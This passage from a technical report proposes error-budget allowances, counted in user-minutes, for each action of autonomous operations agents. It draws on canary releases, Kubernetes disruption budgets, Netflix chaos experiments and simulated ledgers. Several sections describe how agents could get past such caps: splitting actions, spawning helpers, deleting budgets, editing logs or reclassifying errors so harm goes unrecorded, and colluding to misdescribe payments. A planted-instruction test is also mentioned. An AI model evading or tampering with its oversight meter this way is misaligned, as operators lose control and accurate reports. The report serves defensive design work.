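The tail may be even heavier than this. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a blog post on average repair times, simulates incidents from a *power law*, under which extremely long incidents are more common than under a lognormal distribution. The true average was always 15 minutes, but in several simulated months the average of 25 incidents was under five minutes, and then it rose sharply. Someone watching those months would have seen improvement and then collapse, although nothing had changed. The blogger believes that real incidents follow a power law but offers no evidence. According to *Measuring Incident Duration*, a 2022 report from the Verica Open Incident Database found a lognormal pattern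 at some organisations but not at others.

Several practitioners have concluded that average repair times are nearly useless. Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE*, the Google report behind the figures above, calls them "poorly suited for decision making". Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), which draws on 1,856 public incident reports, dismisses duration itself as "shallow data" because two outages of equal length can differ completely in how well people understood them and how risky the repair was. De Vesine and Luck of Datadog warn in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that averaging rare events can produce spurious insights.

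They mainly object to using averages to judge whether a team is improving, and that objection is strong. In the simulations in *Measuring Incident Duration*, reliably detecting a 10% reduction in outage length took 4,000 incidents before the change and 4,000 after it, or about 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. Forecasting needs less precision. If durations vary as much as on the curve above, five past outages of the same kind are enough to estimate the median to within a factor of about three either way. With one past outage, the estimate is good only to within a factor of 12, which is about the order of magnitude that Brown asks for.

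## Existing limits on the disruption one change may cause

An operator who can't predict whether a change will fail, or for how long, can still decide how many users it reaches first. Release engineers do this with a *canary*, a small share of users or machines that gets the new version while the rest stay on the old one.

### Canary releases

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. Engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service, called the *control*, and then either continue the release or return to the old version.

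In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives all the traffic, the whole service fails 20% of its requests, but if it receives 5%, the service fails only 1%. The cost to the error budget is proportional to the traffic exposed, and it stops growing when engineers restore the old version:

cost of a bad canary = canary share × failure rate × time to detect and roll back × active users

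Suppose a new version of the example service fails completely, and engineers need 20 minutes to notice and roll it back. If 1% of users have it, 1,000 people lose 20 minutes each, a total of 20,000 user-minutes, or 0.46% of the monthly budget. If everyone has it, the loss is 2 million user-minutes, or 46%.

Google assumes that detection and rollback take about as long in both cases. This is true only if engineers measure the canary separately. When 1% of the example service's users lose all service, the burn rate for the whole service is 10, too low to set off the fastest alert in Google's recommended set, which fires at 14.4. The next alert would fire after 3.6 hours, by which time the canary would have caused 216,000 user-minutes of lost service. If engineers measure each version separately, the fault is obvious at once, because the canary fails every request and the control almost none.

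How quickly a team rolls back a release depends partly on habit. According to Google Cloud, a team at Google that reasonably suspects an error in a new release rolls it back before investigating. Engineers who rush a fix often fail to solve the problem, or make it worse.

#### How large a canary should be

A small canary costs little when it fails but can miss a fault that affects few people. Here are four sizes on the example service, with the chance that a random canary includes at least one user affected by a fault that strikes one person in 1,000:

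| Canary | Loss if it fails completely for 20 minutes | Share of budget | Chance of including an affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users (0.1%) | 2,000 user-minutes | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1,000 users (1%) | 20,000 user-minutes | 0.46% | 63% |
| 5,000 users (5%) | 100,000 user-minutes | 2.3% | 99% |
| Everyone | 2 million user-minutes | 46% | 100% |

A canary can include an affected user without revealing the fault, since one person's failed requests look much like those caused by a bad wifi connection. If rollback takes 20 minutes, the one-percent limit of 43,200 user-minutes allows a canary of at most 2,160 users, which would often miss a fault this rare.

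Timing involves a similar conflict. A canary released at 4 a.m. loses few user-minutes but probably won't reveal performance faults, which typically appear only under heavy load. A longer canary reveals more, but a team that releases 20 times a day can't wait long for each one. The team also can't easily run several at once, because overlapping canaries make it hard to tell which change caused a problem. Google strongly advises running one at a time.

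Google releases new versions in stages. Engineers judge the first, small canary by clear signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. If it passes, they release the new version to a larger group, which gives them enough data to judge less obvious measures.

A strict limit of 43,200 user-minutes would make the later stages very slow. If each step adds 2% of users and engineers watch it for 20 minutes, a full release takes 50 steps and almost 17 hours. Even then, the limit holds only for faults that appear within 20 minutes of reaching a user. A program that slowly runs out of memory and crashes after a day would reach everyone before the first crash.

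Google is less strict and lets a team with records of past canaries size new ones by how often canaries usually fail, instead of assuming the worst. This makes sense for routine releases that resemble each other, but less so for an agent whose next action may be unlike its previous ones. It also brings back the problem that weighting harm by its probability can make a rare disaster look acceptable.

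The arithmetic also fails when the canary and the control share a database or a network. A new version that overloads a shared database can cut off every user, even if only 1% of them received it. Some actions can't be tried on a few users first. If a service has only one database, an agent that changes its settings changes them for every user.

Canaries are nevertheless routine at some companies. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses them for more than 80% of its service releases. They had not seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of it, because people still inspected the code carefully. But they expected companies to need lighter safeguards if the trend continued.

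### Kubernetes budgets for running copies

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, runs applications on a group of machines called *nodes*. It typically runs an application as several copies, each in a unit called a *pod*. When an administrator empties a node for repairs, the pods on it stop and Kubernetes starts replacements on other nodes. If too many pods stop at once, the application fails.

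Kubernetes' *Disruptions* explains that an application's owner can set a *PodDisruptionBudget*, which limits how many of the application's pods may be down at the same time because of voluntary actions, such as emptying a node. The owner sets either the minimum number of pods that must stay available or the maximum that may be unavailable.

A tool that wants to remove a pod under this limit sends a request to *evict* it. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* lists the possible replies:

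- If enough healthy pods would remain, the server approves the request with code 200 and deletes the pod, usually after giving it time to shut down.
- If too few would remain, the server refuses with code 429, "Too Many Requests", and the tool can try again later.
- If the configuration is faulty, for example because two budgets cover the same pod, the server refuses with code 500.

Suppose an application has three pods on three nodes and its budget requires two healthy pods. An administrator can empty the first node immediately, but can't empty the second until a replacement for the first pod is ready, because only two healthy pods are left.

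This is close to what an allowance for agents would need. The server, not the tool requesting the action, performs the check, and does so before the action happens. The server also updates the number of permitted disruptions as it approves a request, so two tools can't both use the last one.

#### Why it counts copies

Kubernetes can easily count an application's copies, or pods, because the configuration states how many there should be and Kubernetes tests whether each one is ready. It doesn't track how many people each pod serves, so the owner has to convert a tolerable loss of service into a number of pods. For a web front end that shouldn't lose more than a tenth of its capacity, Kubernetes' *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* suggests requiring 90% of the pods to stay available.

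The number of user-minutes lost when one copy stops depends on how the application works, so a budget that permits one missing copy can allow very different amounts of harm. Suppose the example service runs as 50 copies. If any copy can serve any user and the others have spare capacity, losing one may cause users nothing worse than a retry. If each copy holds the data of its own 2,000 users, stopping one for 20 minutes causes a loss of 40,000 user-minutes.

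Despite its name, this budget never runs out, because it limits how many copies are missing at any moment but not for how long or how often. In the second case, an agent that evicted one copy after another could keep about 2,000 people offline all month. That would add up to as many as 86.4 million user-minutes, or 20 monthly error budgets, and Kubernetes would have allowed each eviction.

Percentage limits can also permit more disruption than they seem to, because Kubernetes rounds up the number of pods that may be unavailable. A 1% limit on an application with ten pods permits one to be unavailable, which is 10%. If the application has only one pod, any limit above zero permits a complete shutdown.

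#### What bypasses the budget

Many actions that stop a pod don't go through the eviction check. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* describes removing pods to make room for more important ones, and *Node-pressure Eviction* describes removing them when a node runs short of memory or disk space.

| What stops the pod | Does the budget prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An eviction request, including one from the standard command for emptying a node | Yes |
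| An eviction request for an application that has no budget | No, the server always approves it |
| Someone deletes the pod, or the deployment that manages it | No |
| A gradual upgrade to a new version | No, though the missing pods count against the budget |
| The system needs room for a higher-priority pod | Only if it can remove other pods instead |
| The node runs short of memory or disk space | No |
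| The hardware fails | No, though the missing pod counts against the budget |

Evictions can get stuck when an application is already broken. By default, if too few of its pods are healthy, the server blocks the eviction of unhealthy pods too, so a tool may be unable to remove broken pods when the application needs repair. The official advice for evictions that stay stuck includes waiting a while and then deleting the pod directly, which bypasses the budget. Kubernetes also recommends a setting that always allows unhealthy pods to be evicted. A limit on agents should make a similar exception, because restarting a server that has already failed doesn't interrupt service for anyone who still had it.

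Kubernetes' *KEP-4563* (2024), a proposal for a better eviction system, says that some administrators ignore these budgets, which can cause needless disruption or loss of data. If an application has only one pod, its budget must either block maintenance of the pod's node or allow downtime, which gives administrators a reason to ignore it. The proposal would let an application's own software move data or start a replacement before the old pod stops. Kubernetes lists a first test version for release 1.38.

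An operator can close several of these gaps by giving an agent permission to request evictions but not to delete pods, upgrade applications, or edit or delete the budgets. Without the last restriction, an agent whose eviction request failed could delete the budget and try again.

### Deliberate faults at Netflix

In *chaos engineering*, engineers deliberately break parts of a live service to test whether the rest can cope. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix automated this with its Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP).

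Netflix's internal bookmark service records where each viewer stopped watching a film. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. To test this, ChAP chooses 1% of users at random for the fault and another 1% for comparison. It sends each group to its own two servers, separate from the 180 that handle everyone else, so a server that stops responding doesn't affect other viewers. It then makes the first group's requests to the bookmark service fail and compares how many people in each group start a video.

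Netflix placed four limits on these experiments:

- They ran only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers were likely to be at work.
- All experiments running at once could affect at most 5% of traffic in any of Netflix's three regions.
- None could run while engineers were moving traffic away from a region in trouble.
- ChAP stopped an experiment early if it harmed users too much.

The 5% limit applies to all experiments combined, because ten simultaneous experiments on 1% of users each could reach 10% of users. On the example service, 5% is 5,000 people. If they lost all service, the experiments would exceed the one-percent limit after 8.6 minutes, so the automatic stop would have to take effect before then.

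Netflix's ordinary monitoring data was typically five minutes old. If a fault completely cut off 1% of the example service's users, they would lose 5,000 user-minutes during that delay alone. ChAP therefore used a second system that counted successful and failed video starts every second and delivered the figures within seconds. With a ten-second delay, the users would lose 167 user-minutes before the fault appeared in the data.

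Netflix also checked experiments before running them. A companion program called Monocle generated experiments automatically and ruled out those it classified as unsafe, for instance because its information was out of date or an engineer had recorded that a failure would harm viewers. It did not repeat a failed experiment until somebody had looked at the result.

The automatic stop was less sensitive than Netflix wanted. A single device that kept failing could raise its group's error count, so engineers had to increase the stopping threshold substantially to avoid false alarms. A real fault then had to do more damage before ChAP stopped the experiment. ChAP could also miss faults confined to a rare brand of television, since they barely changed the total number of videos started. Choosing more of those televisions would have helped detect such faults, but Netflix was reluctant to expose more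 of their owners to harm.

The experiments revealed several badly chosen time limits and some services that mattered more than their owners had thought. Basiri and colleagues do not report the total disruption the experiments caused, so the paper is better evidence that a company can apply limits on disruption than that those limits kept harm low.

Most of ChAP's faults were also easy to undo. It instructed software to return an error or to wait, and withdrawing the instruction ended the fault. An operator who treats an agent's action as a chaos experiment can't rely on that, because stopping the agent doesn't restore a database it has deleted.

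### Releases that stop automatically

The best published results for automatic rollback come from Slack. Its programme for safer releases began in mid-2023, and by January 2025 it had reduced hours of customer impact by 90% from their peak. Slack aimed to detect and fix a bad release within 10 minutes automatically, or within 20 minutes by hand. Slack, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, reports a "dramatic improvement" after it introduced automatic rollbacks.

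The figure probably overstates their effect. Slack measured the fall from its worst period, so some improvement was likely anyway. The programme also changed other things, including how Slack deploys software and the company's attitude to safety. But a 90% drop over a year and a half is large, and it is easy to see how an automatic rollback shortens an outage.

A ten-minute target alone would not keep an agent within the one-percent limit. If the whole example service fails for ten minutes, it loses 1 million user-minutes, 23 times the limit. Under this limit, a change that the operator can reverse in ten minutes may reach at most 4,320 users.

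Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, releases software gradually and checks the health of its services during each release. Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues call this *health mediated deployment* in *Scaling with safety*. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, the system reverts a release if the success rate falls unexpectedly. Cloudflare used to send some configuration changes to its whole network instantly, but by May 2026 it was applying the same method to them, according to a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki. A bad setting can do as much damage as bad code, and agents often change configurations too.

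In Cloudflare's system for managing server configuration, a failure halts the release by default. Each halt blocks other configuration changes until a person finds the cause, which is repetitive work that can take a lot of time. An agent that makes hundreds of changes a day could cause many such halts, including false ones.

#### Using the error budget as the trigger

The systems at Slack and Cloudflare show that automatic rollback is practical, but neither company's account shows that budget burn triggers it. Results from a tool that does use budget burn are hard to find. *Error Budgets 2.0 Agentic AI for SLO-Apprehensive Deployments* (Nigam, 2025) proposes such a tool and includes sample code, but reports no deployment.

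Nigam describes the tool as an AI agent, though the sample program consists of two fixed rules. The program blocks a release if less than 5% of the error budget remains, and rolls the release back if the burn rate exceeds 2. An advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can test them, and testing these reveals two problems.

The first problem arises if the burn rate covers the whole service. If a 1% canary of the example service fails 20% of its requests, the overall error rate is 0.2% and the burn rate is exactly 2, so the program lets the release continue. Once everybody has the new version, the burn rate is 200, which uses up a month's budget in 3.6 hours.

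The other problem is the order of the rules. The sample releases the canary and then runs the program, which checks the remaining budget first. If less than 5% is left, the program stops the release without checking the burn rate and leaves the canary in place. A faulty canary therefore keeps running when the service has the least room for more errors. Checking the budget before releasing the canary, and the burn rate afterwards, would avoid this.

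Budget burn is better for deciding whether to start a release than whether to continue one. To judge a canary, engineers should compare it with the control, since the budget also includes failures that the release did not cause. But this comparison can miss a gradual decline that the error budget would reveal. If each of ten releases makes another 0.02% of requests fail, engineers may accept each one as normal variation, although together they raise the error rate to 0.2%, twice what the objective permits.

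### Parts that an allowance could reuse

An allowance for agents could take its first exposure from canary releases, with the size set by how fast the operator can reverse the action:

most users exposed = allowance in user-minutes ÷ minutes to detect and reverse a failure

A server could check an agent's actions before they run, as the Kubernetes server checks evictions. Kubernetes approves an eviction when nobody has set a budget, but the agent's server should refuse any action whose possible reach nobody has estimated. A shared limit like Netflix's would keep several agents from each using a full allowance at the same time.

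The automatic stop should monitor the users whom the action affects, using data only seconds old, and should reverse the action as well as halt the agent. If an action can't be reversed, the operator has to use the time a full repair would take when calculating how many users to expose first. For the database deletion that Brown forecasts, that time is 485 minutes, which would limit the first exposure to 89 users.

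A canary limits the number of people exposed to a change, Kubernetes limits the number of copies unavailable at once, and Netflix limited the share of traffic affected. An agent could stay within all three limits on each action and still use up the month's error budget by repeating the action. The operator would still have to build a component that estimates each action's harm in user-minutes and deducts it from a shared total.

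## An error-budget allowance for each action of an autonomous agent

Companies can already install software that gives an AI agent an error budget. Most of this software tracks how often the agent fails at its own tasks, which is a poor measure of how much it disrupts users.

### Two budgets with the same name

Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, gives an agent an objective such as completing 95% of its tasks over 24 hours. The other 5% is the agent's error budget. In *Agent SRE*, Tyagi describes an agent that fails 60 of 1,000 tasks when its budget permits 50. It has exceeded its budget by 20%, and its operator should slow it down, switch it to a simpler mode or stop it.

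*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in large companies, applies the usual error-budget formula to the number of decisions an agent makes. Invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns count as failures. The agent gets more freedom while much of its budget remains, and human reviewers take over more of its decisions as the budget runs down.

A budget like this measures the quality of an agent's work and counts every failed task equally. An agent that writes 60 bad summaries has exceeded its budget, although nobody lost service. An agent that fails one task in 1,000 has used only 2% of its budget, even if that failure took the whole example service down for an hour, a loss of 6 million user-minutes. An agent can also do harm when it succeeds, since a restart that goes as planned may still cut people off. A cap on harm therefore has to draw on the service's error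 budget, which is what "budget" means from here on.

### Checking the state of the service

Sayali Patil, an engineer who has built automation at Cisco and Splunk, proposes a "resilience budget" in an article for VentureBeat. It estimates how much more stress a service can take before it misses its objective. The operator recomputes it continuously from four live signals:

- the burn rate of the error budget, which is the main input
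- the trend in the response time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed
- how full shared resources are, such as the pool of connections to a database
- changes in what users do, such as completing fewer sessions, which can appear before the machines' own measurements get worse

Every agent and every chaos experiment draws on the same budget, so two teams can't both assume that a shared database has room to spare. If the remaining budget falls below a set minimum, the agent has to wait or pass the decision to a person.

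Patil describes an agent that notices a slow service and restarts its servers, which is reasonable on the evidence it has. But the shared connection pool is 87% full, a database is rebuilding an index, and three other services are handling peak traffic. A rush of requests hits the recovering servers and causes a cascading failure.

The article reports no trial, and it gives no unit for the agent's budget and no formula for combining the four signals. Patil puts the agent's budget near zero when a service is burning its error budget at five times the expected rate. On the example service, that rate means 500 people are without service, and a full month's error budget would last six days. An agent that has to stop acting at that point can't repair the small faults it is best suited to fixing.

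Devineni's *Your Agent Acts Without Checking Your Error Budget* implements a similar idea in code. The agent may make a change only if at least 20% of the error budget remains, no more than three requests are waiting for human approval, and it has escalated no more than 15% of its recent work to people.

The program receives a description of the intended action but does not use it to decide. With 21% of the example service's budget left, about 907,000 user-minutes, it would allow both a harmless restart and the deletion of the main database. It also checks the budget before the approval queue, so when the budget is low and the queue is too long, it directs the agent to escalate to people who are already behind on approvals.

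Both proposals can identify a bad time to act. An allowance also needs an estimate of what the particular action could cost.

### Proposals that put a cost on each action

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents in network and software operations, suggests conditions for approving an action. Two of them come close to an allowance:

error budget after the action ≥ a set minimum

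number of users affected ≤ a set maximum

The review offers these as examples and doesn't claim that existing systems enforce them. The limit on users ignores how long an outage lasts, so a minute offline counts the same as a day. Only the budget condition would catch the longer outage, provided someone had forecast its length.

The blast-radius score from Cai and colleagues includes both traffic and time, though only within one simulated minute. Their system labels each action as low, medium or high risk by comparing its score with those from 50 past incidents, with the boundaries at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. Because the label is relative, an action could do a lot of damage and still count as low risk if most of the past incidents were severe.

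Other designs use units that measure harm less directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) limits how many changes an agent may make in a given time, so a change that affects ten people counts the same as one that affects everybody. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by a consequence score between 0 and 1, and can total the results in a ledger. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists error-budget consumption among the resources an agent's task uses, but its formula is only conceptual.

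None of these proposals assigns a number of user-minutes to each action, and no published system appears to do so. Google's AI Operator takes the state of the error budget into account, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe assigning an amount of it to each action.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes the most complete design of this kind, which measures losses in money. The agents share a running total of the losses that would remain after every refund and repair. A program outside the agents estimates that loss for each action and blocks any action that would take the total over a limit. Mohammadi tested the design only in simulation, on a fleet of purchasing agents, but many of the results apply to units other than money.

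### A procedure for one action

The procedure below combines these proposals with the existing limits on releases, and nobody has published a test of the whole procedure. A control program outside the agent, here called the gate, runs the checks and keeps the ledger.

1. **Estimate the range of user-minutes at risk.** The estimate should include rare, severe outcomes as well as the usual one. Google requires every tool that an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts what an action would affect without changing anything.
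2. **Compare a high percentile of that range with two limits.** It must not exceed the cap for a single action, and it must fit within the budget that nobody has spent or reserved.
3. **Reserve that amount in the ledger,** so that no other agent can use it.
4. **Act in stages,** starting with a few users or servers.
5. **Stop and reverse the action if measured harm reaches a threshold.** The threshold has to be lower than the reservation, because users go on losing service while the system detects and reverses the fault.
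6. **Settle the account.** The gate charges the measured loss and releases the rest of the reservation.

In symbols, where q is the high percentile, the gate approves an action only if both of these hold:

q ≤ cap for one action

spent + reserved + q ≤ error budget

The gate has to reserve an action's error-budget allowance before the agent acts. The blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* describes spending limits that stop an AI model only after the agent has booked a flight or sent an email. Mohammadi tested an automatic stop that acts on losses already observed. The fleet's losses reached 1.03 times the limit when the data was instant and 2.2 times the limit when it was 50 time steps old.

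#### The restart that passes on average

Suppose the cap for one action is 2% of the example service's monthly budget, or 86,400 user-minutes. This is twice the limit used so far, and equals the loss at which Google's fastest suggested alert pages an engineer. An agent is about to restart a group of servers. The restart normally loses 10,000 user-minutes, but there is a 2% chance that it sets off a cascade and loses 3 million.

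average cost = 98% × 10,000 + 2% × 3,000,000 = 69,800 user-minutes

The average is within the cap, but the 99th percentile is 3 million, about 35 times the cap and 69% of the month's budget, so the gate blocks the action.

The agent can propose a safer plan. Suppose there are 50 servers, and restarting them one at a time divides both the normal cost and the worst outcome by 50. Each step then normally costs 200 user-minutes, and 60,000 if it goes wrong, which is within the cap. If the service has already spent 2.5 million user-minutes this month and other actions have reserved 300,000, the first step changes the ledger like this:

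| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 2,500,000 | 300,000 | 1,520,000 |
| After the gate reserves 60,000 | 2,500,000 | 360,000 | 1,460,000 |
| After the step costs 200 | 2,500,200 | 300,000 | 1,519,800 |

If all 50 steps go well, the restart uses the same 10,000 user-minutes as before, but the agent never puts more than 60,000 at risk at once. The job is slower, however, and takes more than eight hours with ten minutes between servers.

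The plan works only if smaller steps do less damage. In Patil's example, the cascade started because a shared pool was nearly full, and one more server might fill it. In that case, the gate should keep the estimate at 3 million, and the agent has to wait for quieter traffic or ask a person.

#### Which percentile to use

Mohammadi's ledger counts each action at the 95th percentile. Under that rule, the restart would count as 10,000 user-minutes and be allowed, because the 95th percentile does not reflect a harm with a 2% chance of happening. The 99th percentile likewise omits any harm with a chance below 1%.

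One alternative is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, known in finance as *expected shortfall*. The table shows all three measures for the restart, a version of it with a smaller chance of a cascade, and the database edit from the forecasting example, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 48.5 million user-minutes.

| Action | Average | 99th percentile | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
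| Restart, 2% chance of cascade | 69,800 | 3 million | 3 million |
| Restart, 0.5% chance of cascade | 24,950 | 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| Database edit | 4,850 | 0 | 485,000 |

With a cap of 86,400, all three actions pass if the cap applies to the average, and two pass if it applies to the 99th percentile. All three fail if it applies to the average of the worst 1%.

Adding the percentiles for separate actions also doesn't give the percentile for their total harm. Suppose an agent makes three restarts, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a cascade. A ledger that uses the 99th percentile records 10,000 user-minutes for each, or 30,000 in total. But the chance that at least one causes a cascade is 1.5%, so the 99th percentile for the three together is about 3 million user-minutes. Mohammadi acknowledges this weakness and notes that expected shortfall avoids it.

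The chances are harder to know. If an operator has seen 100 restarts without a cascade, the true chance of one could plausibly be as high as 3%. It takes about 300 restarts without a cascade to be fairly sure that the chance is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be fairly sure that it is below 0.1%. Few operators have such records for any one action. Without them, the gate should use the worst outcome that the system's design permits, such as every user the action can reach losing service for as long as a full repair takes.

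### Why a cap on each action needs a cap on the total

Suppose engineers remove the cause of the cascade, so that every restart loses exactly 10,000 user-minutes. Each restart uses only 12% of the cap, but 432 of them use the whole month's budget of 4.32 million user-minutes. An agent that restarts the servers every 100 minutes reaches that number in a month. The burn rate averages 1, so the alerts that call an engineer never fire.

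The gate therefore also needs cumulative limits. If the operator lets agents use a quarter of the budget and leaves the rest for releases and hardware failures, the agents share 1.08 million user-minutes a month, enough for 108 restarts. A daily limit of a tenth of this allowance would permit ten restarts a day and stop an agent from using the whole month's allowance in a single day.

Mohammadi uses short periods to limit bursts and long ones to limit slow, persistent losses. The long periods matter because attackers can exploit accounts that reset at the end of each short period. When the simulation reset the account for each of three periods, patient attackers got 72% of their planned transactions through.

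#### Several agents at once

Suppose 100,000 user-minutes remain in the budget and two agents each plan an action that could use 60,000. If both check the balance before either acts, both actions will appear to fit, but together they could exceed the budget by 20,000. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for managing agents' use of computing resources, therefore separates a preliminary check from a reservation, and only the reservation sets part of the budget aside. It releases the reservation if it is certain that the action never started. If nobody can establish what happened, it counts the maximum as used. This rule is sensible for user-minutes too.

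Mohammadi's simulation shows that limits on individual agents may not keep their combined exposure within a company's limit. Fifty agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. A sudden price alert then made buying attractive to all of them. Every order was within its agent's own limits, but without a shared ledger the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a shared ledger, no run exceeded it. A fleet of 1,000 agents without the ledger reached 48 times the limit, but a large multiple is to be expected because the simulation added agents without raising the company's limit.

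Agents seem to react alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents. In one test, researchers planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. On average, a planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents had different tasks. An ordinary alert that reaches 50 repair agents could plausibly have a similar effect.

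A shared ledger doesn't fully solve this, because it adds up losses as if they were unrelated. When the simulated price alert also made losses harder to recover, real losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs even though the ledger showed nothing wrong. Raising the charges once the burst was detected helped only if detection was almost immediate. For a service, 50 simultaneous restarts behind one database are far riskier than 50 separate ones. It would be simpler to let only one agent at a time act on systems that share a critical dependency. Google's control program already checks for concurrent actions before it lets an agent proceed.

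#### Splitting one action into many

An agent that can't get approval for a large action may get it by splitting the action into smaller ones. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, and the individual limits let all of it through. The shared ledger let through $459,000, however finely they split the transfer. This exceeded the $250,000 budget because the ledger charged only about half of each payment against it, on the assumption that the company would recover the rest even in a bad case. A further limit on each agent's share of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

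Splitting a large action into smaller ones is hard to forbid because careful engineers do it too. Restarting 50 servers one by one is good practice if someone checks the results after each restart, but an agent that restarts all 50 within a second is getting around the cap. The gate can separate these cases by counting everything an agent does to one system between two measurements of harm as a single action. If harm is measured every ten seconds, 50 restarts within one second count as one action that could lose up to 3 million user-minutes, so the gate blocks them.

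Agents can also split work by delegating it to helpers. If each helper got a fresh allowance, an agent could increase its total allowance by creating more of them. Under *Bounded Agents* (2026), a helper inherits the amount its parent has already used, and its ceiling can never be higher than the parent's. The operator, not the agent, assigns each resource its share of the blast radius, and the system deducts that share before each action. But two helpers working at the same time would still need one shared balance, or each could use what was left of the parent's allowance.

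### When doing nothing also costs user-minutes

The procedure so far doesn't count the error budget that an outage keeps using after an action is refused. Engineers at Google Cloud count "Bad Customer Minutes", and each minute of degraded service uses error budget whether or not anybody acts.

Suppose a fault has cut off 10% of the example service's users, and an engineer would need 30 minutes to repair it. Waiting costs 300,000 user-minutes. The agent could restart the servers now, with these possible results:

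| Result of the restart | Chance | User-minutes lost in total |
|---|---|---|
| Service recovers after five minutes | 80% | 50,000 |
| No effect, and the engineer repairs the fault | 18% | 300,000 |
| Cascade | 2% | 3 million |

The average loss is 154,000 user-minutes, about half the cost of waiting. The gate would still refuse the restart because of the cascade.

A fairer rule would count only the harm that the agent's action adds. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which prices agents' actions as an insurer might, compares each action with a safe default fixed in advance. If the default here is to wait for the engineer, the cascade adds 2.7 million user-minutes, and the gate still blocks the action. In a total outage, waiting 30 minutes loses 3 million user-minutes. If a failed restart would leave the service down for the same half hour, restarting adds no harm, and the gate can allow it.

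In the partial outage, an operator who always refuses the restart loses an average of 146,000 user-minutes each time to avoid a rare loss of 3 million, and reasonable people could decide that this is not worthwhile. If a person can approve the restart within five minutes, the delay adds at most 50,000 user-minutes of harm, so the operator keeps most of the benefit and somebody has looked at the risk. The default also needs to be realistic. If the gate's calculation has an engineer always arriving within 30 minutes, it will refuse too many repairs on nights when nobody answers.

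### When the budget is empty

A service that has used its whole error budget is probably the one that most needs repair, yet under a strict ledger an agent could not make any repair that carries risk. Patil's floor and Devineni's 20% threshold would stop the agent even before the budget ran out. Google's example policy for human teams exempts emergency fixes from a freeze, and agents need a similar exemption.

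In Mohammadi's simulation, a burst of purchases used up the budget, which stopped even routine orders until the next period. Letting a supervising authority approve up to 50 further orders in each period restored 93% of the traffic and added $75,000 of exposure. The ledger recorded these exceptions in a separate account, so approving them didn't raise the ordinary limit.

For the example service, the emergency account could reserve 5% of a month's budget, or 216,000 user-minutes, for repairs. The gate would first confirm that the action addresses an open incident, as Google's control program does. A person would then approve it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends tying each approval to one exact action and letting it expire, so that an agent can't use permission for one restart to carry out another.

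Without a further rule, an agent could gain access to the emergency account by causing an outage. If the agent's own action started the incident, a person should choose the repair. The agent should still always be able to undo its last step, so the original reservation for that step should include the error budget needed to undo it.

### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

An allowance limits harm only if the agent can't change the figures that the gate relies on. An agent could change them without bad intent. It might restart the servers that collect request logs, and the logs would then omit every failure during the restart. It might clear a noisy alert by reclassifying the errors behind it as harmless. If an operator keeps choosing the agents with the least recorded disruption, some of those chosen will be agents whose harm wasn't recorded.

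Existing designs deal with this by keeping the controls outside the model. In *ARBITER* (2026), a system for repairing applications on Kubernetes, a language model may choose only from a fixed list of actions, and ordinary rule-based software handles budgets, approvals and rollbacks. Google separates the agent that investigates from the program that carries out changes, and gives engineers a "red button" that pauses all agents' actions at once.

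Mohammadi applies the same separation to the charge for each action. A trusted registry classifies each payment based on the tool and the request, so a purchasing agent can't get a lower charge by describing a non-refundable payment as refundable. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, the agent incurs the highest charge that could apply. In simulations where colluding agents could misdescribe their payments, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

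If the allowance is measured in user-minutes, the agent should have no permission to edit the logs, the definition of a failure, the estimates of each action's harm or the ledger. The gate should treat missing data as lost service. The operator also needs a source of outage reports that the agent doesn't handle, such as user complaints. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it was the main way engineers learned of many outages. Complaints arrive too slowly to stop an action, but they can show that the ledger undercounted the lost service.

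The meter can also overcount harm. Thurgood notes that load tests and misclassified errors can use up a budget without affecting any real users. People, but not the agent, should be able to correct such entries.

When Mohammadi set the charges at half their correct value, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, with no warning. At four times the correct value, the ledger blocked 95% of the proposed purchases by value. People soon notice when the ledger blocks almost everything, but they may not notice that charges are too low until the loss happens. It is therefore safer to start with charges that are too high and lower them as records accumulate.

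### Training an agent to stay within a limit

Instead of checking an agent's actions from outside, an operator can build the limit into the way the agent learns to choose them. The standard mathematical model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent observes the state of a system and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and a limit on the expected total:

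maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

If the agent is rewarded for successful repairs and disruption is measured in user-minutes, the best policy repairs as much as possible while keeping average disruption within the limit. Many versions discount later steps. With a discount of 1% a step, a loss after 100 actions counts for only 37% of its size. An error budget counts a minute lost on the 30th of the month as much as one lost on the 1st, so the operator should use the undiscounted total for the period.

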